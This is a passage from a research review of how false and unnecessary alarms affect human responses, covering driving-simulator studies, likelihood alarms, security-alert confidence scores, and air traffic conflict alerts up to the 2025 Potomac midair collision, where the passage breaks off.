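The experiment's design favoured unnecessary alarms, however. The 12 harmless events were milder versions of four of the dangers, so the alarms drew drivers' attention to the kinds of situation that would later become dangerous. Most unnecessary alarms on a real road would teach drivers less about the dangers ahead.

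Drivers with unnecessary alarms also braked more often at the harmless events than drivers who met the same events without an alarm. In signal detection terms, they may have become better at recognising hazards (a higher d′) or readier to brake at anything (a lower threshold). Lees and Lee note that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A lower threshold would produce the increased braking at both harmless and dangerous events, and frequent unnecessary braking is itself risky on a busy road.

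The accurate system also had a disadvantage. Among drivers who were not distracted, those with accurate alarms took longer to release the accelerator at the dangerous events than those with unnecessary alarms or no system. Lees and Lee suggest that the drivers with accurate alarms had begun to wait for them. Drivers with unnecessary alarms often reacted before the alarm sounded. Half an hour without a system error may have been enough to make some drivers less watchful, which would raise their risk if the system missed a danger.

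Among distracted drivers the result reversed, and those with any of the three systems released the accelerator sooner than those without one. Even alarms that were wrong 71% of the time could bring a driver's eyes back to the road. But a quick first reaction did not necessarily lead to firm braking, and drivers whose system gave false alarms still slowed no more overall than drivers without a system.

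None of the systems made a detectable difference at the sudden final event. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups. With only eight drivers in each combination of system and distraction, Lees and Lee could have detected only large effects. They advise designers to put more effort into removing inexplicable false alarms than into removing unnecessary alarms, but warn that drivers may find unnecessary alarms annoying after longer use.

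### When the first alert is false

Lees and Lee did not compare drivers whose first alarm was true with drivers whose first alarm was false, so their experiment could not show whether the order of true and false alarms mattered. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) studied this order in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, using an alert for drivers to make way for an emergency vehicle. Such alerts can easily be false because the system predicts the vehicle's most likely route, and the crew may take another.

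Eighty drivers, aged 19 to 85, drove at 120 km/h on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each received three alerts, about eight minutes apart. In a true alert, an emergency vehicle travelling at 165 km/h caught up with the driver about 18 seconds after the alert began. In a false one, the alert lasted 18 seconds and no vehicle came. Half the drivers received the alerts in the order true, false, true, and the other half in the order false, true, true. The drivers knew the experiment would involve new technology, but not what kind.

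Weibull and colleagues measured how many seconds each driver delayed the emergency vehicle by staying in its way. The table shows the average delays.

| Order of alerts | Delay at the first true alert | Delay at the second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.58 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.45 s | 3.95 s |

A single false alert thus had a large effect when drivers had no other experience of the system. If a driver held 120 km/h throughout, a delay of 8.45 seconds would leave the emergency vehicle stuck behind them for about half a minute. After one true and one false alert each, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

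This pattern is consistent with drivers judging the alert by the share of earlier alerts that were true. Before the first true alert, one group had received no alerts and the other had received one false alert. Before the last alert, both groups had received one true alert and one false one. Weibull and colleagues similarly suggest that the proportion of false alerts matters more than their order. They cite two earlier experiments with forward collision warnings in which false alarms changed drivers' behaviour only when they outnumbered true ones.

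The slower drivers may not have distrusted the alert. When a true alert began, the emergency vehicle was about 225 metres behind, so a driver could check the mirror before giving way. After a false alert, it is reasonable to wait until the vehicle is in sight. Waiting delays the emergency vehicle, but it is little trouble for the driver and avoids a needless lane change. Drivers whose first alert was false also had not yet seen what the alert was supposed to signal.

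The lack of a difference at the last alert does not prove that drivers had recovered completely, because the published standard errors are compatible with a remaining gap of two seconds or more in either direction. The drivers who began with a true alert also delayed the ambulance longer after their false alert (3.6 seconds, up from 1.58), although this increase was not statistically significant. No group received only true alerts, so the experiment does not show how quickly drivers would have moved over by the end if the system had never been wrong. Weibull and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which drivers who received some false warnings moved over less readily than drivers who received only true ones.

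The form of the alert also mattered. Drivers who heard a voice asking them to make way delayed the emergency vehicle by 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who saw the same message on the dashboard. Weibull and colleagues found no sign that false alerts did more harm in one form than in the other, but with about 20 drivers in each combination, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

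### Misses and false alarms in road videos

The video experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* separated timing errors and misses from false alarms. Participants watched one- to five-second clips from real dashboard cameras, rather than driving, and pressed keys when they saw a hazard that would require an immediate response.

In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 licensed drivers indicated whether it was on the left or the right. In one block of trials, the warning system signalled 80% of the hazards with three beeps and missed the other 20%. The beeps began half a second or a quarter of a second before the first visible sign of the hazard, at the same moment, or a tenth of a second afterwards.

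At all four timings, including the late one, people responded sooner with beeps than without them. When the beeps came half a second early, people responded on average 0.08 seconds after the first sign of the hazard, compared with 0.29 seconds when the beeps and the hazard coincided. They could respond this fast because road hazards develop gradually and people could often see where one was about to appear. The misses did no measurable harm, since people were about as fast on the silent trials as in a separate block with no beeps.

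The second experiment added clips without hazards, which made false alarms possible. Forty-eight other drivers watched 200 clips with the warning system on, and half the clips contained a hazard. For one group, the system was right 80% of the time, with 80 hits, 20 misses, 20 false alarms and 80 correct silences. For the other group, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. The data favoured no benefit by about 12 to 1 for response time and 19 to 1 for accuracy. Although people did not use the beeps to find hazards, they had evidently heard them, because after a false alarm they were quicker to report that a clip had been safe.

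People may have learned from the false alarms to ignore the beeps. The paper points out that participants heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, whereas the simulator experiments that found benefits from imperfect warnings used eight or fewer. It suggests that drivers may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they start ignoring a system, whatever the false-alarm rate. If so, drivers could still come to ignore a system with a good PPV if it gave many alerts. This is hard to test with these data because the groups that heard 20 and 50 false alarms both ignored the beeps.

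Other differences between the experiments could explain the result. When every clip contained a hazard, people could safely respond to the beeps and only had to choose left or right. When half the clips were harmless, they first had to decide whether there was a hazard. Average response times with simultaneous beeps rose from about 0.3 seconds to 1.7 seconds. Part of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from people being more willing to guess, and accuracy was about three percentage points lower with the earliest beeps than with none.

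People also needed little help. They found about 93% of hazards correctly, so beeps that were right 80% of the time were less accurate than the people themselves. Lees and Lee's distracted drivers had much more to gain, and alarms with a PPV of only 29% made them react sooner. A warning with many false alarms may help a distracted driver even if it is worthless to one who is already watching the road. This is difficult to design for because the same driver is attentive at some times and distracted at others, and may learn to ignore the system after hearing many unnecessary alarms.

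### Short drives with frequent hazards

Simulator sessions give drivers months' worth of alarms in less than an hour. In Lees and Lee's simulator study, drivers heard up to 17 alarms in about 16 miles. In a field test that Lees and Lee cite, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning and received about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false warnings. At that rate, a driver on real roads would take about 2,700 miles to hear 12 false alarms, and would have weeks to forget or complain about each one.

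Frequent hazards also keep people prepared. A driver who has braked for two emergencies in ten minutes expects another, and will probably respond faster than someone who has driven for a year without one. The response times from these experiments are therefore shorter than they would be in ordinary driving. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because every group expects an emergency. Lee and colleagues regard repeated emergencies as an efficient way to test warnings, which is probably right for comparing an early warning with a late one. Repeated emergencies are less suitable for studying trust, because they give drivers unusually quick and clear evidence of how good the system is.

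The lack of real danger has less predictable effects. Drivers may go faster when a crash cannot hurt them, or obey an alarm because they think the experimenter wants them to. The drivers in Lees and Lee's study, at least, did not brake at every alarm or neglect the road for the touch-screen task. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that simulator and on-road tests gave similar results for some intersection warnings. That supports using simulators to measure whether drivers slow down for a warning, but not necessarily how they feel about a system after many false warnings.

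Some experimenters have also restricted drivers' choice of speed. Lees and Lee told drivers to keep to 35 miles an hour and reminded them if they did not, and Weibull and colleagues had drivers use cruise control. This made responses easier to compare, but it prevented drivers from speeding up in response to a better system, whereas Yamada and Kuchar's drivers chose a higher speed when the system missed fewer threats. Both experiments therefore provide evidence about compliance but little about whether better warnings encourage riskier driving.

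Neither experiment included a miss, although Lees and Lee acknowledge that they would have needed one to measure reliance properly. Such a miss should follow a long run of correct warnings, which is difficult to arrange in a simulator. Several of Weibull and colleagues' drivers complained of boredom after 20 minutes.

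## Experiments that change the design of the alert

Designers who cannot improve a sensor can still change the information in its alerts and when they sound. An alert can show how likely the danger is or where it is. A system with a camera on the driver can stay silent while the driver watches the road. Researchers have tested several such changes on volunteers, mostly in sessions of a few hours or less.

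### Alerts with several levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has three or more states, each representing a different likelihood that the danger is real (Balaud and Manzey, 2015).

Suppose the designer of the hypothetical system that gave 45 hits and 95 false alarms on 1,000 occasions adds a second, stricter threshold. Evidence above it triggers a "warning", and evidence between the two thresholds triggers a "caution". If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and 1% of safe occasions set off a warning, the counts are roughly as follows.

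| Signal | Danger | No danger | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Caution | 15 | 85 | 100 | 15% |
| Silence | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |

The same sensor still gives 140 alerts, but the warnings now have a PPV of 75% and the cautions 15%, compared with 32% when all the alerts sounded alike.

Whether having two levels helps depends on the stakes. An operator who responds only when PPV is above C / (C + B) benefits from them if that threshold is between 15% and 75%. If a needless response does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. The operator should then ignore every two-state alarm, but with two levels they can respond to the 40 warnings and catch 30 dangers. If the benefit of a correct response is 50 times the harm of a needless one, the threshold is 2%. The operator should then respond to cautions too, so the levels make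 no difference for someone who follows this rule.

Levels help more when people match their response rate to the PPV. Someone who answers 32% of the two-state alarms makes 45 responses and catches about 14 dangers. Someone who answers 75% of warnings and 15% of cautions also makes 45 responses, but catches about 25.

Alerts with levels also save some effort for operators who can check them. If a check takes half the effort of a needless response, it is worth checking all 140 two-state alarms. With levels, it is better to answer the warnings immediately and check only the 100 cautions. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had this kind of saving in mind in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, which describes how operators who get many false alarms either ignore them, which harms safety, or check them all, which takes time from other work.

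Researchers have tested likelihood alarms since at least 1988. In an experiment that year, people did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers came from a "signal". A coloured light or a synthetic voice told them how likely a signal was. The results indicated that such displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four states. Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four states and the most with two.

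A two-state alarm with a higher threshold may work as well as an alarm with more states. *Do we really need more stages?* (2020) compared four systems while people did two tasks at once: a two-state alarm with a low threshold, one with a high threshold, and likelihood alarms with three and four states. Only the four-state alarm and the high-threshold alarm improved on the low-threshold one in how well the person and the alarm together told danger from safety. The high-threshold alarm missed more dangers on its own than the others did, but it led to the fewest missed dangers overall.

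This result is surprising, because a high-threshold alarm in the example above would sound only for the 40 warnings and miss 15 more dangers. People could make up for those misses by responding to its alarms more consistently and watching more closely when it was silent. An operator who ignores cautions misses the same 15 dangers anyway. The result supports Sorkin and Woods's case for choosing a threshold that suits the machine and its operator together. It also means that researchers who compare a likelihood alarm only with a low-threshold alarm may credit the levels with a benefit that a higher threshold would have given more simply.

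Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a third level to their cockpit traffic alert. Their two-level alert already had a positive predictive value (PPV) above 0.7, so there were fewer false alarms for a third level to separate out.

The lower level is the weak point of the design, because people may neglect it even when the stakes justify a response. The students in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment looked into only about a quarter of their low-likelihood signals, which was sensible given how they were scored. But if operators did the same with the cautions in the example above, they would neglect about 11 of the 15 real dangers. Where a miss could do great harm, a designer should probably tell people what to do at the lower level, as well as that the danger is less likely.

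### Telling people the error rates

Operators usually have to learn from experience how often an alarm is wrong, though it would be easier to tell them. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They recruited 70 people at a Canadian university to search sonar images of the seabed for mines. The researchers had added artificial mines to half the images. In some blocks of images, an automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine.

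Everyone used the aid at two settings, with 100 images at each. The higher setting gave more false alarms and fewer misses, but the aid was right on 83% of images at both settings.

| Setting | False alarms (50 images without a mine) | Misses (50 images with a mine) | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| High | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

Before each block, the researchers told half the participants the false alarm rate. These participants rated their trust in the aid higher than the others did (p = 0.04). They were also about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the setting where the aid did. Staying consistent was an advantage because half the images contained a mine at either setting.

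However, neither the aid nor knowing its false alarm rate made people detectably better at finding mines. After some practice, participants were right on 84% of images without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% with it. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the aid at the high setting than in their second block without it.

The information was also partly wrong. According to the published script, participants heard that the aid would give a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials. Those rates applied only to images without a mine, so the true shares of all trials were 12% and 6%. Participants also appear to have been told that the aid would find fewer mines at the high setting, when it actually found more, although this may be a printing error in the script. Informed participants trusted the aid more even though they had heard it gave twice as many false alarms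 as it did. The openness, or feeling better prepared for the errors, may have affected their trust more than the number did.

Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research should give people the PPV instead. People need that figure when an alert appears, but in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant, most students who knew that their alarm had a PPV of 0.1, and could not check it, ignored it almost every time. Accurate information can correct an operator who underestimates an alarm's reliability. But it gives operators no reason to answer an alarm that is usually false, unless they also learn how serious a miss would be.

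### Earlier alerts that show where the danger is

Jones changed collision warnings in two ways so that drivers could have early alerts without losing trust in them. The first change added a mild early alert before the urgent one, so that the driver would ease off slightly and be ready to do more. The second showed the driver which object had set off the early alert. This should help the driver find the hazard faster and make an unnecessary alert easier to accept, because the driver can see the reason for it.

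Twenty-four MIT students drove in a simulator while reading maps and looking out for police cars. Each student faced eight hazards, such as an oncoming car turning across the road, two with each of four systems. The late alert, a yellow bar with a sound, came 2.4 seconds before a predicted collision. The early alert, a silent yellow frame, came 5.4 seconds before. The frame either stayed in a fixed place above the dashboard or surrounded the hazard and moved with it.

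| System | Hazards that reached the late threshold (of 48) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 |
| Late alert only | 23 | 3 |
| Early alert in a fixed place, then late alert | 20 | 2 |
| Early alert around the hazard, then late alert | 12 | 1 |

(The thesis prints 23 of 48 as 58%, but it is 48%.)

The frame around the hazard roughly halved the number of situations that became urgent. An early alert without a location helped little, so the location seems to have mattered more than the extra time. Jones reports that the moving frame did significantly better than each of the other systems. The evidence is weakest for the comparison with the fixed frame, where a simple two-sided test of 12 against 20 gives a p-value of about 0.08. There were too few collisions to compare the systems. Drivers avoided a crash in about nine out of ten urgent situations, whichever system they had.

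The early alerts worked less well on drivers who did not know about them. During training, before drivers had heard that their car had an alerting system, a car ahead swerved off the road and revealed a stopped vehicle. Drivers who received an early alert tended to respond later than those who received only the late one, and all three collisions with the stopped vehicle happened in the early-alert groups. Each group had only eight drivers, so chance could explain the difference. Jones suggests that the unfamiliar signal confused the drivers, which would also be a problem for someone driving a rental car.

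Three-quarters of the drivers found early alerts useful, and more were confident in the moving frame (63%) than in the fixed one (50%). Some admitted to becoming complacent with the system and said they paid more attention to the road without it. When the moving frame falsely marked an empty spot beside the road, drivers in the examples Jones shows slowed more cautiously than they did for the fixed frame. Jones warns that frequent false alerts like these could draw attention away from something important or make the driver lose trust in the system.

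### Staying silent when the driver is attentive

Most collision alerts go to drivers who have already seen the hazard. SAVE-IT, a US government project led by the car parts maker Delphi, tried to remove these alerts with a camera that tracked which way the driver's head was turned. The system cancelled a lane-departure alert if the driver had faced forward at any moment in the previous two seconds.

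The ordinary forward-collision alert assumed that a driver who was not braking would take 2.6 seconds to respond. The adaptive version assumed a shorter time if the driver was facing forward, which delayed the alert, and a longer time if the driver had looked away for more than about a second, which triggered it earlier. A delay often cancelled the alert, because the driver braked or the other car turned off in the meantime.

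In *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*, LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008) had 12 members of the public drive a route of about 85 miles between Ann Arbor and Detroit, and 11 completed it with both versions.

| Alerts per 100 miles | Ordinary | Adaptive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure | 9.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Forward collision | 6.0 | 2.4 | 60% |

The team also applied the adaptive rules to recordings from two earlier field tests. With perfect head tracking, the rules would have cancelled all 236 lane-departure alerts in the sample and an estimated 70% of the forward-collision alerts.

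The system could suppress an alert the driver needs. Reviewers watched video of all 53 forward-collision alerts that the adaptive version suppressed on the road, and in every case the driver seemed attentive. But nobody came close to crashing in those 2,000 miles, so there was little chance of seeing a harmful suppression.

The recordings were a harder test because they included 30 forward-collision alerts that earlier analysts had judged potentially useful. The adaptive rules would probably have delayed 16 of them. In 11 of those 16 cases, the driver appeared to be watching the road already, and in the other five the reviewers could not be sure. On a second review, eight of the 30 alerts seemed clearly valuable, and the rules might have delayed four of those. LeBlanc and colleagues doubt that any of the 30 situations would have ended in a crash, since a driver hits the back of another vehicle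 only about once in 117 years, but they conclude that the delays could still reduce the margin of safety.

A driver can also face forward without paying attention. A drowsy driver whose head stays upright gets no lane-departure alert, despite badly needing one. LeBlanc and colleagues advise adding a separate drowsiness detector, but a driver who is lost in thought would get no alert from either system.

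The alerts that remained were not obviously more useful. All ten remaining lane-departure alerts went to drivers who had been watching the road. In eight cases the camera had missed a brief look forward, and in two the driver had turned towards a mirror while still glancing ahead. Drivers in the recordings looked away more often when a forward-collision alert was false, perhaps because there was nothing ahead to watch. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore warn that false alerts could make up a larger share of the remaining alerts. If so, adaptive suppression would relieve alarm fatigue by issuing fewer alerts, but could worsen the cry-wolf effect by lowering their PPV.

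Drivers' ratings make the adaptive version look more successful than it was. Average annoyance with unnecessary lane-departure alerts fell from 2.25 with the ordinary version to 1.09 with the adaptive one, on a scale that went up to 5. But a score of 0 meant that the driver had received no warning, and six of the 11 drivers received no lane-departure alert during their adaptive drive. If all six answered 0, the other five averaged 2.4, so the alerts they received were about as annoying as the ordinary ones. When asked which version they would buy, two drivers chose the adaptive one, two chose the ordinary one and six wanted both.

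A safer design would alert distracted drivers earlier without ever delaying alerts for attentive ones. LeBlanc and colleagues suggest this for commercial cars whose alerts already come late. The evidence that it helps is thin. On a test track, drivers typed in a destination while the car ahead braked. In the 27 trials where the alert surprised them, drivers with the adaptive version braked sooner after the other car began to slow. But the difference was not significant among the seven drivers who were surprised with both versions. Attentive drivers would also still get all their unnecessary alerts.

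### Confidence scores and explanations

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each alert, such as a 70% probability that a network connection is an attack. The score works like a likelihood alarm with a hundred levels. The operator can compare each alert's score with C / (C + B), but only if the scores are calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 70% of the alerts with a score of 70% are true.

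*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies this idea to security operations centres, where analysts decide which computer alerts to investigate. It assumes that missing an attack costs ten times as much as investigating a false alarm, so an alert is worth investigating if its probability of being an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows the results for one of two detection models on a public dataset of network traffic.

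| What the analyst sees | Assumed cut-off | Missed attacks | False alarms investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score and recommendation | 9% | 77 | 18,007 |

No analysts took part. A fixed cut-off replaced the person's decision in each row, and Chowdhury and Tanvir only plan to run the study with 40 human participants. The fall in missed attacks therefore shows the effect of a program lowering its threshold from 50% to 9%, and is not evidence that people who see a calibrated score will do the same.

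The simulated analysts also had unlimited time. The lowest cut-off gave them about 33,000 more alerts to investigate than the 50% cut-off. A real team might not get through them all, and would miss some of the attacks listed as caught in the table.

The design also included a label for uncertain alerts, with a rule that analysts should investigate these even if the score was below the cut-off. But the label applied only to scores between 45% and 55%, well above the 9% cut-off, so the rule never changed a decision. An experiment with people would still be needed to find out whether seeing the label makes them more careful.

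An explanation gives the reason for an alert, for instance by listing the data features that contributed most to it. In Lee and See's terms, it gives the operator information about process as well as performance. This could help an analyst reject a false alarm quickly, but it could also make a wrong alert more convincing. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which people misunderstood explanations and placed too much trust in models that seemed easy to interpret. Jones's moving frame is a very simple explanation that a driver can compare with the road at a glance, which is much easier than checking a list of data features.

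### Effects on later alerts

A design that improves the response to one alert may make people less willing to respond to the next. To measure this effect, an experimenter has to expose people to different designs for a while and then give them all the same true alert. Lees and Lee did this for false and unnecessary alarms, and Weibull and colleagues did it for a single false alert, but the designs above have had weaker tests.

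Experiments on likelihood alarms come closest to testing whether false cautions make people slower to answer warnings, because participants answered alerts repeatedly and their results reflect what they learned. But a count of errors over a whole session does not show this effect. Showing it would require a comparison with people who heard the same warnings and no cautions. Knocton and colleagues also used long runs of images but gave no feedback during them, so participants often could not tell that an alert had been false.

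Jones planned only one false alert for each early system, and each driver met two hazards with it. LeBlanc and colleagues gave each driver a single trip of about two hours with the adaptive version and did not test whether drivers responded better to rarer alerts. Both studies therefore mainly show the immediate effects of an alert's design and drivers' opinions of it.

Lees and Lee's results give some indirect support to alerts that show their cause, since drivers who could see what had triggered an unnecessary alarm kept responding to later ones. A frame around a car that then turns off the road should have a similar effect. A frame around an empty verge could discourage them from responding, because it would make it obvious that the system had detected something that wasn't there.

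## Air traffic control: alert records and an accident investigation

Air traffic controllers hear false alerts throughout their careers and are accountable if they ignore a true one, whereas volunteers in the design experiments encountered a few false alerts over a few hours. Control centres also record radar and radio traffic, so researchers can reconstruct what a controller did before and after each alert. Researchers who searched such records for a cry-wolf effect did not find one, although the records have gaps that could hide it.

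### How a conflict alert works

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon be closer together than the rules allow. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes how software projects the path of each aircraft forward for a set time and gives an alert if the projected distance between two aircraft falls below a minimum. The projection has to reach far enough ahead for the controller to notice the alert, find the aircraft on the screen, decide what to do and speak to the pilots, and for the pilots to turn or climb.

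The software often has no information about what the pilots are about to do. For example, two aircraft may be flying towards the same point from opposite directions, and one may be due to turn away in 12 seconds. The software projects both paths straight ahead and gives an alert, which stops once the radar has picked up the turn. Projecting less far ahead would avoid this alert, but it would give controllers less warning of a real conflict.

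The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the system at Washington's Reagan National Airport in its accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Three algorithms search independently for linear, maneuver and proximity conflicts. Some predict the aircraft's paths, while others use their current positions. The controller gets the same signal whichever algorithm detects the conflict. A tone sounds, the letters "CA" flash beside both aircraft on the radar display, and both aircraft appear in a list in the corner of the screen. The controller has to use other information to judge how serious the conflict is.

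### Five centres with different shares of false alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks from around the time of 497 alerts. The alerts came from five en-route centres, which control aircraft flying between airports. The researchers classified each alert as true or false, and counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. (Their journal article on this research gives 45% of 495 alerts.)

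Controllers at centres with a larger share of false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them more slowly. These centres did not have more losses of separation (aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow) either. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

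In the laboratory, by contrast, volunteers responded more slowly or less often as the positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm fell. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a PPV of 53% (47% of alerts false) is still well above the 39% at which Getty and colleagues' volunteers responded quickly. Controllers also have far more at stake than volunteers playing for points. Because a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, they have good reason to at least check every alert, even when only about half are correct.

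Controllers can also see the aircraft on radar and talk to the pilots, so they can usually check an alert. In the simulated chemical plant, being able to check alerts almost removed the cry-wolf effect. The early responses fit this explanation, because a controller who acts before an alert must have found the conflict without it.

If this explanation is right, however, the radar tracks are weak evidence about how controllers treat alerts. If controllers at all five centres had ignored every alert and relied on their own scanning, they would still have resolved most real conflicts, regardless of how many false alerts they heard. Wickens and colleagues would have seen much the same pattern. Only conflicts that the controller had overlooked could reveal a cry-wolf effect, and radar tracks do not show what the controller had noticed.

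Training may matter as well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, requires controllers to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert "without delay" and take appropriate action. Laboratory volunteers had no such duty and much less skill. The comparison between centres cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of independent information, because all the controllers had both. A simulator experiment could separate them by testing trained controllers with and without a radar display on which to check the alerts.

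With only five centres, researchers could also easily miss a moderate cry-wolf effect, because a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The centres may differ in other ways too. For example, if those with the most complicated traffic had both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, the experience could have cancelled out the effect of the false alerts.

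### How controllers respond to alerts

Radar tracks also miss any response that does not change an aircraft's path. Allendoerfer and colleagues used voice recordings as well, covering 607 conflict alerts at five en-route centres and at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. When controllers responded, they told the pilots of more than 90% of the aircraft about the other traffic, but gave only about a third an instruction such as a turn or a change of height. If controllers in the five-centre study behaved similarly, many of their responses would not have appeared in the radar tracks.

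| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts examined | 231 | 376 |
| Alerts with no response from the controller | 62% | 44% |
| Highest estimate of unnecessary alerts | 87% | 81% |

Controllers did not necessarily neglect the unanswered alerts. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get too close. About half the aircraft involved in alerts were military flights, training flights or helicopters, and controllers had agreed the movements of many of these aircraft in advance. Other alerts were too short for a response to have had any effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues calculate that a controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond. At the facilities whose software recorded exact durations, 31% of en-route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, and 36% of terminal alerts lasted 15 seconds or less.

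The highest estimates also count alerts that came after the controller had already acted. Among aircraft that received a response, 67% received it before the alert. Adding this share of the answered alerts to the unanswered ones gives almost exactly the published figures:

en route: 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.67 ≈ 0.87

terminal: 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.67 ≈ 0.82

These are upper limits, and Allendoerfer and colleagues write "as many as" before each. An alert can still be useful after a controller has spoken to a pilot, for instance by showing that the pilot has not turned. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a later paper by the same researchers (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), estimated that only 62% of en-route alerts and 44% of terminal alerts were unnecessary, the same percentages that went unanswered.

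Most of these were nuisance alerts rather than false alarms, so controllers could probably see what had caused them. As with Lees and Lee's drivers, that may limit the harm to trust. But the alerts still interrupt controllers, sometimes while they are giving the instruction that will resolve the conflict.

Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that so many nuisance alerts probably make controllers less sensitive to real ones. They base this on research in other fields, because their own records contain no case in which a controller ignored an alert and an error followed. They also found no operational errors in a wider sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, which is reassuring, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a rate as high as about one error in 500 alerts.

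The paper also cites the laboratory estimate that people do better without an aid if its reliability is below 70%, and questions whether alerts that are mostly unnecessary help controllers much. The comparison is misleading because the laboratory estimate counts the times an aid is correctly silent, while the paper's own figures cover only alerts.

When controllers responded only after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a first traffic advisory and 88 seconds for a first instruction. These long delays could be a sign of a cry-wolf effect, but controllers may also have judged that they had time to see how the situation developed. Three instructions that were clearly about the conflict had a median delay of about four seconds. Controllers could evidently respond quickly when they thought it necessary, although this is based on only three cases.

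The harm from excessive alerts can be easier to see in how people treat the equipment. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation in which the NTSB found that someone had used paper and masking tape to muffle a loudspeaker that warned when an aircraft was flying too low. Making such warnings louder but no less frequent would probably give people more reason to muffle them.

Controllers can also suppress an alert officially, but many alerts end before it is worth entering the command, and supervisors and controllers worry about being blamed if an error follows. A suppressed alert may also fail to return if the situation gets worse. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a function like an alarm clock's snooze button, which would bring the alert back if the conflict lasted too long or became more urgent. They also recommended testing alerts with several levels. In their example,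 a distant conflict would produce only slowly flashing letters, a closer one would add a slow, low tone, and an imminent one would have a fast, high tone.

### Two true alerts in eleven months

Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a system with a far lower PPV. Their 2024 paper, from Cranfield University, covers 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged only two to be true, which gives a PPV of 0.6%. (The paper gives the share of false alerts as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others, but 313 of 315 is 99.4%.)

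| Aircraft actually involved | Alerts |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| One | 229 |
| Two, with enough distance between them | 55 |
| Two, too close together | 2 |

Most of the false alerts occurred because the system sometimes failed to combine its two sources of tracking data, radar and the positions that aircraft broadcast. It then showed one aircraft as two in the same place and warned that they were about to collide. Controllers caused other false alerts by closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload. The software then gave an alert about the departing aircraft and another one, even though they were safely separated in height.

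Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply inhibited the alerts. Even at this PPV, checking is the better policy if catching a real conflict is worth more than about 160 times the effort of a check, and preventing a possible collision is surely worth much more than that.

Seven of 26 controllers is a substantial minority. The system produced fewer than one alert a day, so their behaviour looks more like a cry-wolf effect than alarm fatigue. But they were reporting what they usually did, and the survey gave them only two options. Controllers who can see at once that an alert concerns one aircraft shown twice may have a good reason to inhibit it. There were only two true alerts in 11 months, too few to measure how often controllers missed a real one.

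The airspace had no incidents involving a false or missed alert during the study. Controllers had other, more accurate tools that warned of conflicts earlier, which may explain how they worked safely with such poor last-resort alerts. A controller in an airport tower may have much less time to respond to a conflict.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as an American Airlines flight collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, and the helicopter was following a charted route along the river. Even if both were correctly positioned, a helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching the same runway.

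NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy presented the investigators' analysis in testimony to Congress (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although there were enough staff to divide the work. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. He had earlier felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that the crew could see it and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft by eye. The controller agreed. The table shows what happened next.

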